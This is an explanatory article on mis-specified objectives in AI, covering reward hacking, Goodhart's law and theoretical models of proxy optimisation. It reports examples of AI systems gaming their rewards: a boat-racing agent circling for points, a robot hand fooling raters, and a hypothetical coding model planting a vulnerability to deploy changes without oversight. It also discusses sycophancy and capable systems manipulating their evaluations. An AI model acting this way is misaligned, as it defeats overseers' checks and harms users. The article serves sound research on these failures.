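# Mis-specified objectives and the growing space of possible objectives in more complex AI systems

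## What an objective is and how it can be slightly wrong

An AI system works towards an objective, which may be a score to raise, tests to pass, ratings from human judges, or an instruction in ordinary language. The objective stands in for what the designers want and is almost always simpler. When the difference affects the system's behaviour, the objective is mis-specified, and a capable system can satisfy it very well without doing what the designers want. Much of the research comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to receive more. Mis-specification becomes harder to rule out as systems take on larger tasks with more tools, because more outcomes are possible, including more that people would object to.

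*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. The researchers trained the agent to raise its score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

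Designers could not have foreseen this from the scoring rule alone. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) think the agent probably would not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had had no lagoon. Points for collecting items along a path are a reasonable incentive to follow the path unless the items reappear. Designers therefore have to judge a reward together with the environment in which the system will pursue it.

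An *outcome* is everything people care about that results from what the system does. In CoastRunners, it is the whole run of the race, including the fires. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action, and designers train or ask the system to make that number large. The *true objective* is the reward function that would express what the designers want, and usually nobody writes it down. The *proxy objective* is what they use instead, which in CoastRunners is the game's score.

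Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, connect these terms in a simple model. Write ρ(o | π) for the probability of outcome o when the system follows policy π, r\* for the true objective and r̂ for the proxy. A very capable system follows the policy π̂ that gives the largest value of

Σₒ ρ(o | π) r̂(o),

the average proxy reward over everything that might happen. What the designers get from that policy is

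Σₒ ρ(o | π̂) r\*(o).

The system uses all its knowledge of its environment to raise the first sum. The second sum rises with it only to the extent that the two reward functions agree on the outcomes the system can bring about.

*Mis-specification* is any difference between the proxy and the true objective that can change which policy scores best. Doubling every reward, for example, is not mis-specification, because the best policy stays the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of work on language models, defines a proxy as mis-specified whenever it fails to preserve the true ranking of outputs. That test is too lenient when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10, which preserves the ranking. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes has a true expected value of 5, while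 the middle outcome is worth only 1. But the proxy scores the gamble at 5 and the middle outcome at 9, so a system that maximises the proxy will choose the middle outcome over the gamble.

*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy score in a way that lowers, or fails to raise, the true score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises a weaker notion that theorists also use, in which a proxy is *hackable* if it scores some policy above another that has a higher true score. Hackability depends only on the proxy and true reward functions, so it does not determine whether the policy a system ends up with will be good, poor or disastrous. The CoastRunners score was hackable before anyone trained an agent on it, and the agent that later hacked it harmed nobody.

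The agent in the boat race learned a wrong reward well, but a system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this failure, in which the system learns to pursue something else that agreed with the reward during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

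### Three kinds of error

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort mistaken proxies into three kinds, with road traffic as the illustration.

The proxy may include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, which is called misweighting. Suppose a city wants short commutes and also gentle acceleration, to keep carbon emissions down. If its reward function includes both but gives acceleration too little weight, a traffic controller that maximises it will shorten commutes in ways that produce extra emissions.

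An ontological error is a wrong measure of the right thing. For example, congestion could be measured by commute time or by average speed, and a traffic controller that raises average speed need not shorten the average commute. The same error occurs in offices. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, describe managers who want employees to understand a topic and so require them to attend a yearly training session, which the employees mostly ignore. The boat race is another example, because the boat's objective used points to measure progress.

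Finally, the measure may be sound but cover too little of the world. A city that finds it too costly to monitor speed on every road may monitor only the highways, and its controller can then do well by pushing congestion onto local streets. The measure can also cover too short a period. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, imagines a model that writes code and gets good feedback whenever a change goes live. The feedback misses subtle faults that appear only afterwards.

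*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still cites the scheme in its account of the field. The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. Pan and colleagues class a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as an ontological error, but one could also call it a misweighting that gives political cost a weight of zero. The distinction matters most when a designer tries to fix the objective. A designer can correct a bad weight by changing a number, but no choice of weights will turn average speed into commute time. A scope error may persist because wider measurement is too expensive.

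### Objectives in code, in ratings and in words

Designers can write an objective directly in code, for instance as a count of the tests a program passes, but this works badly when success is hard to define precisely. Dragan, who worked one day a week for six years at the self-driving car company Waymo, gives two examples of aims that are hard to define. One is passenger comfort, and the other is when a car should cross double lines, which is illegal in California but sometimes what people want the car to do. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) recommends replacing each such aim with one or more measurable quantities. If the system might game these measures, the designer should choose a varied set, so that gaming all of them would require behaviour close to the original aim. This depends on the measures failing in different situations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei,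 Olah and colleagues, 2016) had suggested combining several rewards for the same reason, but warned that some bad behaviours may score well on all of them.

The second way to specify an objective is to learn it from people's judgements. Usually, people compare two pieces of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, and train the system to score highly on its predictions. Nobody has to write a formula for comfort or tact, but errors now come from the people judging. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand from a single angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues. Dragan offers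 a hypothetical example with higher stakes, in which a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The model breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation, and the user sees a confirmed booking and gives a thumbs up. In both cases, the rating accurately recorded how the result looked to the person giving it.

Past decisions can also serve as judgements, and they bring their own distortions. Rudner and Toner cite an Amazon tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars and was trained on the résumés of people the company had already hired. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates but used resemblance to earlier recruits as a proxy, and the tool marked down résumés containing words such as "women's".

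The third route is an instruction, which is now the usual way to give a language model a goal. An instruction always leaves things out. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a request specifying every detail of an image might have to be as large as the image itself. Hardly anyone needs such a request, but problems arise when an instruction leaves out details that matter.

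AI systems can infer more of what people leave unsaid than they could a decade ago. Around 2015, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean up a room would clear away an elaborate house of cards because it could not tell that anyone valued it. By 2024, Google's Gemini model, if asked, would say that the person probably cared about the house of cards. Dragan's concern has changed as a result. A model may be able to predict what people would object to while its training still rewards something else, and developers lack a dependable way to turn the prediction into the objective. One obstacle is that the same model may reverse its answer to a moral question when the question is reworded.

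*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when instructions omit a restriction. It gave 48 computer tasks to five language models, each running in four different harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its tool calls). Every task had a full version and versions with some information blurred or missing. With full instructions, the agents completed the task in 77.0 per cent of runs and kept to its restrictions in 98.7 per cent. When the experimenters left the restrictions unstated, completion was 77.5 per cent and compliance 4.7 per cent, and no run achieved both. Completion rates alone would not have revealed the change. These figures measure how much of the intended behaviour had depended on a few sentences of the instructions. They do not measure disobedience, because the agents had not received the rules by which the experimenters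 judged them, and the test environments deliberately included tools for reaching protected information.

Adding principles to an instruction fills gaps, but it also creates a different problem, because the more principles there are, the more ways they can conflict. AI developers publish specifications, which are documents of principles meant to govern how their models behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found cases where principles in OpenAI's specification contradict one another, and other cases where several interpretations are defensible.

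### How the space of objectives can grow

The *objective space* is the set of reward functions under consideration. It can grow in three senses, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

In the first sense, the system can reach more outcomes. The proxy may be unchanged, but it now has to rank outcomes that its designers never had to consider. Dragan's coding model is an example. While people check every change, the model scores well by writing changes that pass their checks. If they later give it wider permissions so that it can run experiments, it may score highest by planting a vulnerability that lets it put further changes live without oversight. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common in this way. They compared it to software, where longer programs have more bugs, and argued that the more complicated an agent and its available strategies are,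 the more likely it is that one of those strategies exploits the reward. How well the analogy holds depends on whether the added strategies lead to outcomes that the proxy ranks wrongly.

The space of possible objectives also grows when more qualities of each outcome matter. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real room has many other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls. M R and colleagues measure the loss by treating the value of a result as the weighted share of the wanted details that it contains. An evaluation can be judged by a similar share, its *coverage*, which is the portion of the things that matter about an output that the evaluation examines. If all details have equal weight, an evaluation that examines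 ten of them has a coverage of one half when twenty matter and one tenth when a hundred do.

These two kinds of growth often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A stronger Go program reaches positions that no earlier player reached, but the rules still determine who has won, so a designer who wants a winning program can state that objective exactly. Conversely, a letter-writing program that moves from casual notes to legal correspondence may produce text of the same length from the same vocabulary, but far more about each letter can be wrong.

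The third sense concerns the class of reward functions treated as candidates for the true objective or the proxy. Marklund and colleagues admit every function that assigns a number to each outcome. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains against a narrower set, the plausible proxies that remain sufficiently correlated with the true reward. A traffic planner might consider only weighted sums of commute time and acceleration, so that candidates differ only in the ratio of the two weights. The planner's choice of class doesn't change the road or the controller. A wider class reflects weaker assumptions about what people might want. A claim about what "most" objectives lead to has no definite meaning until its author specifies the class and how to weight its members.

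## Theory: objectives that leave something out

Many objectives go wrong because they leave something out. Economists studied this problem in employment contracts before AI researchers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought it would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought it would shift teachers' time from curiosity, creative thinking and writing to the basic skills that standardised tests cover. Both predictions can be right, because a bonus affects what people work on as well as how much they work.

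How large the bonus should be depends on how the tasks interact. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. Let k be the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task when the worker puts one more unit into the measured task. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

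B₁ − kB₂.

If the tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus is half of what the measured work is worth when k is one half, and zero when k is 1. When work on one task makes the other easier, k is negative, and the best bonus is larger than B₁.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without some of these. The best contract pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for finishing on time. This assumes that contractors will do some work without a bonus and divide their time as the homeowner asks. Even a small bonus for punctuality gives them a reason to spend all their time on it. The nearest equivalent in AI is to optimise the measured part of a task less strongly and rely on whatever good behaviour the system already has.

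An employer who cannot measure performance well can also restrict the worker's other activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, some of which employ their own salespeople while others use independent representatives on commission. The best predictor that a firm would employ its own was difficulty in measuring each person's sales. The equivalent for an AI system would be to withhold some tools or permissions.

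### Attributes that share a resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the same idea to AI systems. It describes the state of the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L. People's true utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Because the attributes share limited resources, a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

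If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

The loss from this need not be large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level u, for every such proxy, under two conditions:

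- For every u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The lower the level u, the lower this floor may have to be.

The compactness condition is also necessary. If it fails for some u, the system can maximise some proxy while true utility keeps returning to at least u. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the condition holds. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resources spent on it adds less utility, while the attributes that supply those resources become scarcer and more valuable.

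For example, suppose there are ten units of a resource to divide among four attributes, and true utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. An even split gives 4 ln 2.5, or about 3.7, which is the best possible. Now suppose the proxy includes only two of the attributes, and the system reduces the other two to 0.01 units each. Utility is then

2 ln 4.99 + 2 ln 0.01 ≈ 3.2 − 9.2 = −6.0.

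Lowering the floor to 0.0001 reduces utility to about −15.2. The two favoured attributes gain almost nothing from this, since they already had nearly all the resources. The loss has no limit, because the logarithm of an amount goes to minus infinity as the amount approaches zero.

The same system can look beneficial at first. Suppose each attribute starts with one unit, so that utility is zero, and six units are spare. If the system uses the spare units first, the two attributes in the proxy rise to four units each and utility rises to about 2.8. After that, the system can raise the proxy only by taking resources from the omitted attributes. Utility falls below zero once each omitted attribute has less than about 0.21 units. Early success with a proxy is therefore weak evidence about what harder optimisation will do.

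### How much depends on the floor

Much of the damage in this example comes from the logarithm. Suppose the proxy and the resource limit stay the same, but utility is the sum of ln(1 + x) over the four amounts x. An attribute with no resources then contributes zero instead of a huge negative number. The even split is worth about 5.0, and putting everything into two attributes still yields about 3.6.

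The loss is also limited in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example. A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, these rise to about 7.1 each while diversity and well-being fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. That is worse than a starting point with diverse content and a healthy community. Diversity and well-being don't fall below zero because the limit applies to squares, so negative values would also count toward it and leave less room for revenue and engagement quality.

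In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth makes the related criticism that the theorem shows only that utility would fall if some floor were low enough, not that it will fall in a given case. In Neth's example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can be negative. A system that maximises happiness alone reaches a total of about 4.25, which is up from 4 if the world starts with 2 of each, but down from 6 if it starts with 3 of each. Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although optimising a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

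Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, a system that fully optimises the proxy will leave people worse off than they were. Actual Balance is easier to apply to a real case than compactness, because it requires a comparison with the present and no assumption about unlimited losses. To show that it holds, someone has to argue that no gain elsewhere would make up for losing the omitted attribute.

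Both results concern the end of the process. They do not establish how quickly harm arrives, or whether a system stops before it does.

### Two remedies

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the system leave the omitted attributes as they are. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the example with ten units, a system that starts with one unit in each attribute would end with four in each of the two included attributes and one in each of the two omitted ones, for a utility of 2.8.

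The other remedy is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes on which an extra unit of resources would do most good. Utility then rises over each interval, provided that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the rate of revision. If the system could be wasteful, it might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. If the remedies are combined, so that each proxy includes only the attributes where resources currently do the most and the least good and the system holds the others constant, the process reaches the best possible state. In the example, the system would move resources from an attribute with 4 units to one with 1 until both had 2.5, and then do the same with the other pair.

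Both remedies require knowledge that designers usually lack. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) imagines a growing tree whose height the proxy omits. A system required to keep the height constant would have to keep cutting the tree. The same reviewer notes that finding the attributes that matter most at each moment requires knowing the true utility function, and designers who knew it could use it as the objective. Neth adds that people use proxies largely because some attributes are hard to measure, but the second remedy may require measuring any of them.

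Another reviewer rejected the set-up altogether, arguing that it assumes a system that can perform arbitrary actions, whereas designers build AI for specific tasks whose objectives they can test. This objection is weaker for an agent that uses many tools to carry out open-ended work.

### More tools and more ways to fail

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to such agents. They start from five axioms. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity; call their number N. The evaluation covers only K of them, where K is less than N. The system responds to the evaluation. It has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions. Finally, the number of dimensions grows with the number of tools T according to

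N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2.

The first term reflects that the agent can use each tool well or badly. The second counts pairs of tools, since an agent might, for example, feed one tool's output wrongly into another. The constant α (0 < α ≤ 1) is the share of pairs that interact in a way that matters.

Each dimension has a weight w in the true objective, and each covered dimension also has a weight r in the evaluation. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to a preference for the true objective that the system has already acquired. The system then acts as if the weight of a covered dimension were λr + (1 − λ)w, and that of an uncovered dimension (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang define the *distortion index* D as this effective weight divided by the true weight w:

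- for a covered dimension, D = λr/w + (1 − λ);
- for an uncovered dimension, D = 1 − λ.

Uncovered dimensions always have the lowest index. Since effort on any dimension has diminishing returns, the system gives each uncovered dimension less effort than would be best. For example, suppose λ is 0.8 and human raters reward pleasing answers at 1.5 times their true worth and accurate answers at half theirs. The index is then 1.4 for pleasing the user, 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for anything the raters do not notice. The system will flatter users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy.

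Wang and Huang argue that developers can calculate the index before releasing a system, because they can examine how a reward model responds to each dimension. Developers still have to estimate λ and the true weights, and to list the dimensions, and the list will omit any quality that nobody thought of. Wang and Huang also conclude that a covered dimension receives too much effort whenever its index is above 1. This does not follow, because only the ratios between indices affect how the system divides its effort. Suppose three dimensions are equally valuable, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and their indices are 1.1, 10 and 0.2. The dimension with index 1.1 receives about 1 per cent of the effort, although a third would be best.

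The main result about tools is that coverage (K/N, the share of dimensions that are checked) falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of dimensions and every check has some minimum cost. The number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose that a fifth of tool pairs interact (α = 0.2) and that developers can afford 1.5 checks per tool. With ten tools there are 10 + 0.2 × 45 = 19 dimensions and 15 checks, so coverage is 79 per cent. With 100 tools there are 1,090 dimensions and 150 checks, so coverage is 14 per cent. In this example developers can check every dimension for up to six tools, so they could not foresee the problem from their experience with a small set.

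The argument for slower spending is that connecting a new tool costs a developer roughly the same each time, whereas testing it against every existing tool costs more with each addition. Wang and Huang propose checking the consequences by giving the same model tool sets of different sizes and measuring dimensions that the evaluation does not cover. They report no results from this experiment and no measurement of α.

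### When attributes do not compete

Both theories assume that attributes compete for something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do so by assuming that C rises with every attribute. One of the NeurIPS reviewers remarks that the proofs depend heavily on assumptions of this kind. If the two omitted attributes in the ten-unit example had their own supply of five units, which the system could not use for anything else, the system would have no incentive to reduce them, because doing so would not raise the proxy.

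Improving one attribute can also improve another. For example, careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so an evaluation that covers only accuracy would improve coherence too. Wang and Huang agree that this reduces the distortion but argue that some remains unless every uncovered dimension is perfectly correlated with covered ones.

Economists have measured how much difference this makes. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, uses a similar model to calculate how much of the best attainable surplus an employer keeps when paying a worker according to a distorted measure. The surplus is the value of the work minus its cost to the worker. When tasks are independent and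 equally costly, and risk does not matter, the share is

cos² β,

where β is the angle between two lists of numbers: the true values of the tasks and the weights that the measure gives them. If N tasks are equally valuable and the measure includes K of them with equal weight, the share is K/N.

Budde then extends the formula to tasks that interact. If two tasks are equally valuable and the employer rewards only one, the employer keeps a share (1 − k)/2 of the surplus, with k defined as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the bonus. That share is half if the tasks are independent (k = 0), three quarters if k is −1/2, and one quarter if k is 1/2. The same omission can therefore be mild or serious, depending on how the tasks interact, which the objective does not specify.

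None of these losses exceeds the whole surplus, because the employer sets the strength of the bonus and can reduce it when the measure is poor. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model, nobody makes a similar adjustment, and the system keeps optimizing until the proxy cannot rise any further.

### One judgement that covers many qualities

Wang and Huang argue that having one judge assess the whole result does not remove the need for a separate check on each dimension. The judge's score is a single number, they reason, so it controls only one of the N dimensions, and coverage is 1/N.

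A single score can depend on many qualities. In Wang and Huang's model, the true objective is one number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. If an evaluator's score equalled that sum, a system that maximised the score would do what the designers wanted, however many qualities there were. The result of a game of Go is a score of this kind. Budde's formula leads to the same conclusion. When the weights in the measure match the true values, the angle between them is zero and the employer loses nothing. If an overall score responds equally to 80 out of 100 equally valuable and independent tasks, the employer keeps 80 per cent of what it would get with matching weights.

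In practice, it matters which qualities change a judge's score, and by how much. In the robot-hand experiment, the people judging could not see the gap between the hand and the object from the camera's angle. A judge who reads only an agent's final report may likewise miss a harmful step the agent took earlier. A single score also makes it harder for developers to tell which quality the system has neglected. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* shows that even an evaluation that reflects every quality can fail if it trades them off at the wrong rates.

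So a good overall judge could keep coverage from falling as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang's argument does not rule this out, but it is a reason to test judges on interactions between tools, which are easy to overlook.

### When most interactions matter little

Wang and Huang's formula measures coverage by number, so a trivial interaction reduces it as much as a vital one. Suppose that, in the example with 100 tools, the correct use of each tool is worth 1 and each of the 990 interactions is worth 0.01. With 150 checks, developers could cover all the tools and 50 interactions, worth 100.5 out of a total of 109.9. Coverage would be 14 per cent by number and 91 per cent by value.

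This does not remove the problem if the number of interactions keeps growing. With 1,000 tools there are 99,900 interactions, and 1,500 checks cover only about half of the total value. Coverage by value would remain high only if interactions became less important, or a smaller share of pairs interacted, as the number of tools grew. A smaller share seems plausible for many systems. If each tool interacted with only four others, there would be three dimensions per tool, and 1.5 checks per tool would cover half of them at any scale. Wang and Huang defend a positive α by arguing that combining tools that do not interact would bring no benefit. That argument rules out complete independence, but it does not show that a new tool must interact with a constant share of the others.

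Developers also need to know which interactions matter. If an agent can read private files and send email, that one pair of tools creates a serious risk, and developers have to identify the pair before they can check it. A low average value per interaction therefore gives some reassurance about ordinary performance, but much less about rare accidents.

### Falling coverage and the size of the loss

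Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking worsens without limit as the number of tools increases. They prove that coverage tends to zero. To get from lower coverage to greater distortion, they rely on a relationship they attribute to an earlier proposition, but that proposition does not contain it.

In their model, the relationship can even reverse. Suppose again that all dimensions are equally valuable, that quality is the square root of effort, and that λ is 0.8. The table gives the value the system produces as a percentage of the most it could produce with the same effort. In the third column, the evaluation gives each covered dimension its true weight. In the fourth, the evaluation's total weight stays equal to the true weight of all N dimensions, so each covered dimension gets more weight as coverage falls.

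| Tools | Coverage | Value if each covered dimension keeps its weight | Value if the total weight stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 93% | 92% |
| 100 | 14% | 75% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 91% | 15% |

In the third column, the loss shrinks again at very low coverage. The system spends only a small part of its effort on the few covered dimensions and divides the rest among the others in the right proportions. With no coverage, there would be no distortion, because the system would rely entirely on the preferences it had already acquired, which the model assumes are correct. In the fourth column, the loss grows steadily until the system achieves almost none of what it could have. Training on a narrow reward can influence a system as strongly as training on a broad one, so the fourth column may be more realistic, but this is an additional assumption.

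In Wang and Huang's model, value never falls below zero, because qualities start at zero and can only increase with effort. An uncovered dimension is therefore just neglected. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system can take resources away from things people already have, so utility can fall far below its starting level. An agent that omits a useful test from a program fits Wang and Huang's model, while one that deletes the user's files to make room for its own fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The number of uncovered dimensions does not determine which kind of failure occurs.

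The theories also differ on the effects of greater capability. Wang and Huang prove that a system that can exert more effort improves every dimension on which it works, so greater capability with the same tools and evaluation is beneficial, though less so than it could be. They conjecture that above some capability threshold, a system gains more by making its outputs hard to evaluate than by improving them, and its value to the designers could then fall as capability rises. They argue that the returns to honest work diminish while the returns to manipulation grow with capability, so manipulation must eventually become more rewarding. They have not proved that a single such threshold exists, and whether it does depends on how easily a system can degrade the evaluation.

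## Theory: objectives that are almost right everywhere

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still score some outcomes wrongly. The damage depends on whether the errors are small everywhere or only on average.

Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true value for every outcome. The policy that scores best on the proxy then has a true value of at least its proxy score minus ε. Its proxy score is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, which is at least that policy's true value minus ε. The *regret*, the true value lost compared with the best available policy, is therefore at most 2ε, however capable the system is.

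A small average error gives no such protection. Imagine 10,000 outcomes, half of them worth 1 and half worth −1. The proxy scores them all correctly except one bad outcome, which it scores 9. The average error is only 0.001, and a check of 100 random outcomes would miss the mistake 99 per cent of the time. But maximising a score favours outcomes that are overrated, so a system that can bring about any outcome will choose this one, and the designers get −1. If the proxy had instead underrated one of the 5,000 good outcomes, the system would have chosen another good one, and the designers would still have got 1.

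### More outcomes and more noise

Each additional outcome is another opportunity for an exploitable error, one large enough to make a bad outcome score highest. If each outcome independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of such an error, the probability that 100 outcomes contain none is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. For 10,000 outcomes, it is about 0.005 per cent. Someone who tested outcomes at random would find the same error rate in both cases. To have a 90 per cent chance of no such errors among 10,000 outcomes, designers would need to reduce the rate to about one in 95,000.

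Independence is a strong assumption, because errors often have a common cause, such as a camera angle that hides depth. If the 10,000 outcomes fall into 100 families, and the proxy is either right about every outcome in a family or wrong about every one, the chance of an error-free proxy is again 90 per cent. New kinds of outcome add much more risk than new variations on a kind that the proxy already scores correctly.

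Errors can also be moderate and affect every score. Suppose a system picks the best of 1,000 candidates whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds independent normal noise of the same size. On average, the winner has a proxy score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The other half of its score is noise, because noise accounts for half of the variance in scores. Choosing by true value would have given about 3.2, so using the proxy loses about 0.9, which is the regret. With a million candidates, the winner's proxy score averages about 6.9 and its true value about 3.4, while choosing by true value would give about 4.9. The regret grows to about 1.4, but selecting from more candidates still raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to 3.4.

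This is a mild case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise:

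- Regressional: the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between them. An example is choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in the extreme cases that strong optimisation reaches.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal occur together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selecting for its score produces longer answers that are no better.
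- Adversarial: someone, or the system itself, deliberately games the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, by using Bayes' theorem to discount noisy scores. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 4 with noise of variance 1 implies an expected true value of 2, while a score of 5 with noise of variance 4 implies only 1, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. But the correction requires knowing how noisy each score is, and it doesn't change the ranking when all scores are equally noisy.

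### When a few errors are very large

The effect of selection depends heavily on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution in which errors exceed x with probability 1/x² (for x of at least 1) is heavy-tailed.

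If the example with 1,000 candidates has errors of this second kind instead of normal noise, the largest error will typically be around 38, while few true values exceed 3. The candidate with the largest error nearly always wins, and the winner's true value averages less than 0.1, compared with 2.3 with normal noise. With a million candidates, that average falls to about 0.003, so more selection makes the result worse.

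Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and consider accepting only candidates that score at least t. Suppose V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, X is *subexponential* (a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail), and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Then, as t rises, the average true value of the accepted candidates approaches what it would be without selection. If the tail of X is instead lighter than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, this average rises without limit. The first result is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests, because the designers end up no worse off than they were at the start.

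Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. When V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value of candidates scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With equal and independent noise this is m/2, as in the first example. The expression is negative only if a + c, the covariance between the proxy and the true value, is negative. So with normal distributions, a proxy that starts positively correlated with the true value remains useful however hard the system selects. Among the top scorers, the correlation between the proxy and the true value shrinks towards zero, but their true value still rises, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect benign.

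Selecting for a high proxy score can also produce a lower true value than not selecting at all. In one constructed example, true values have a mean of 1 and cannot fall below zero, and large errors occur mainly where the true value is small. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², candidates that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If the probability is 1/x³, a lighter tail, the average falls to about 0.000001. A designer therefore needs to know both how large the errors can be and which outcomes the proxy overrates.

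### Why almost every proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) examines when a proxy and a true objective are *unhackable*, meaning that they never rank two policies in opposite orders.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot must choose which rooms to clean without randomizing. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

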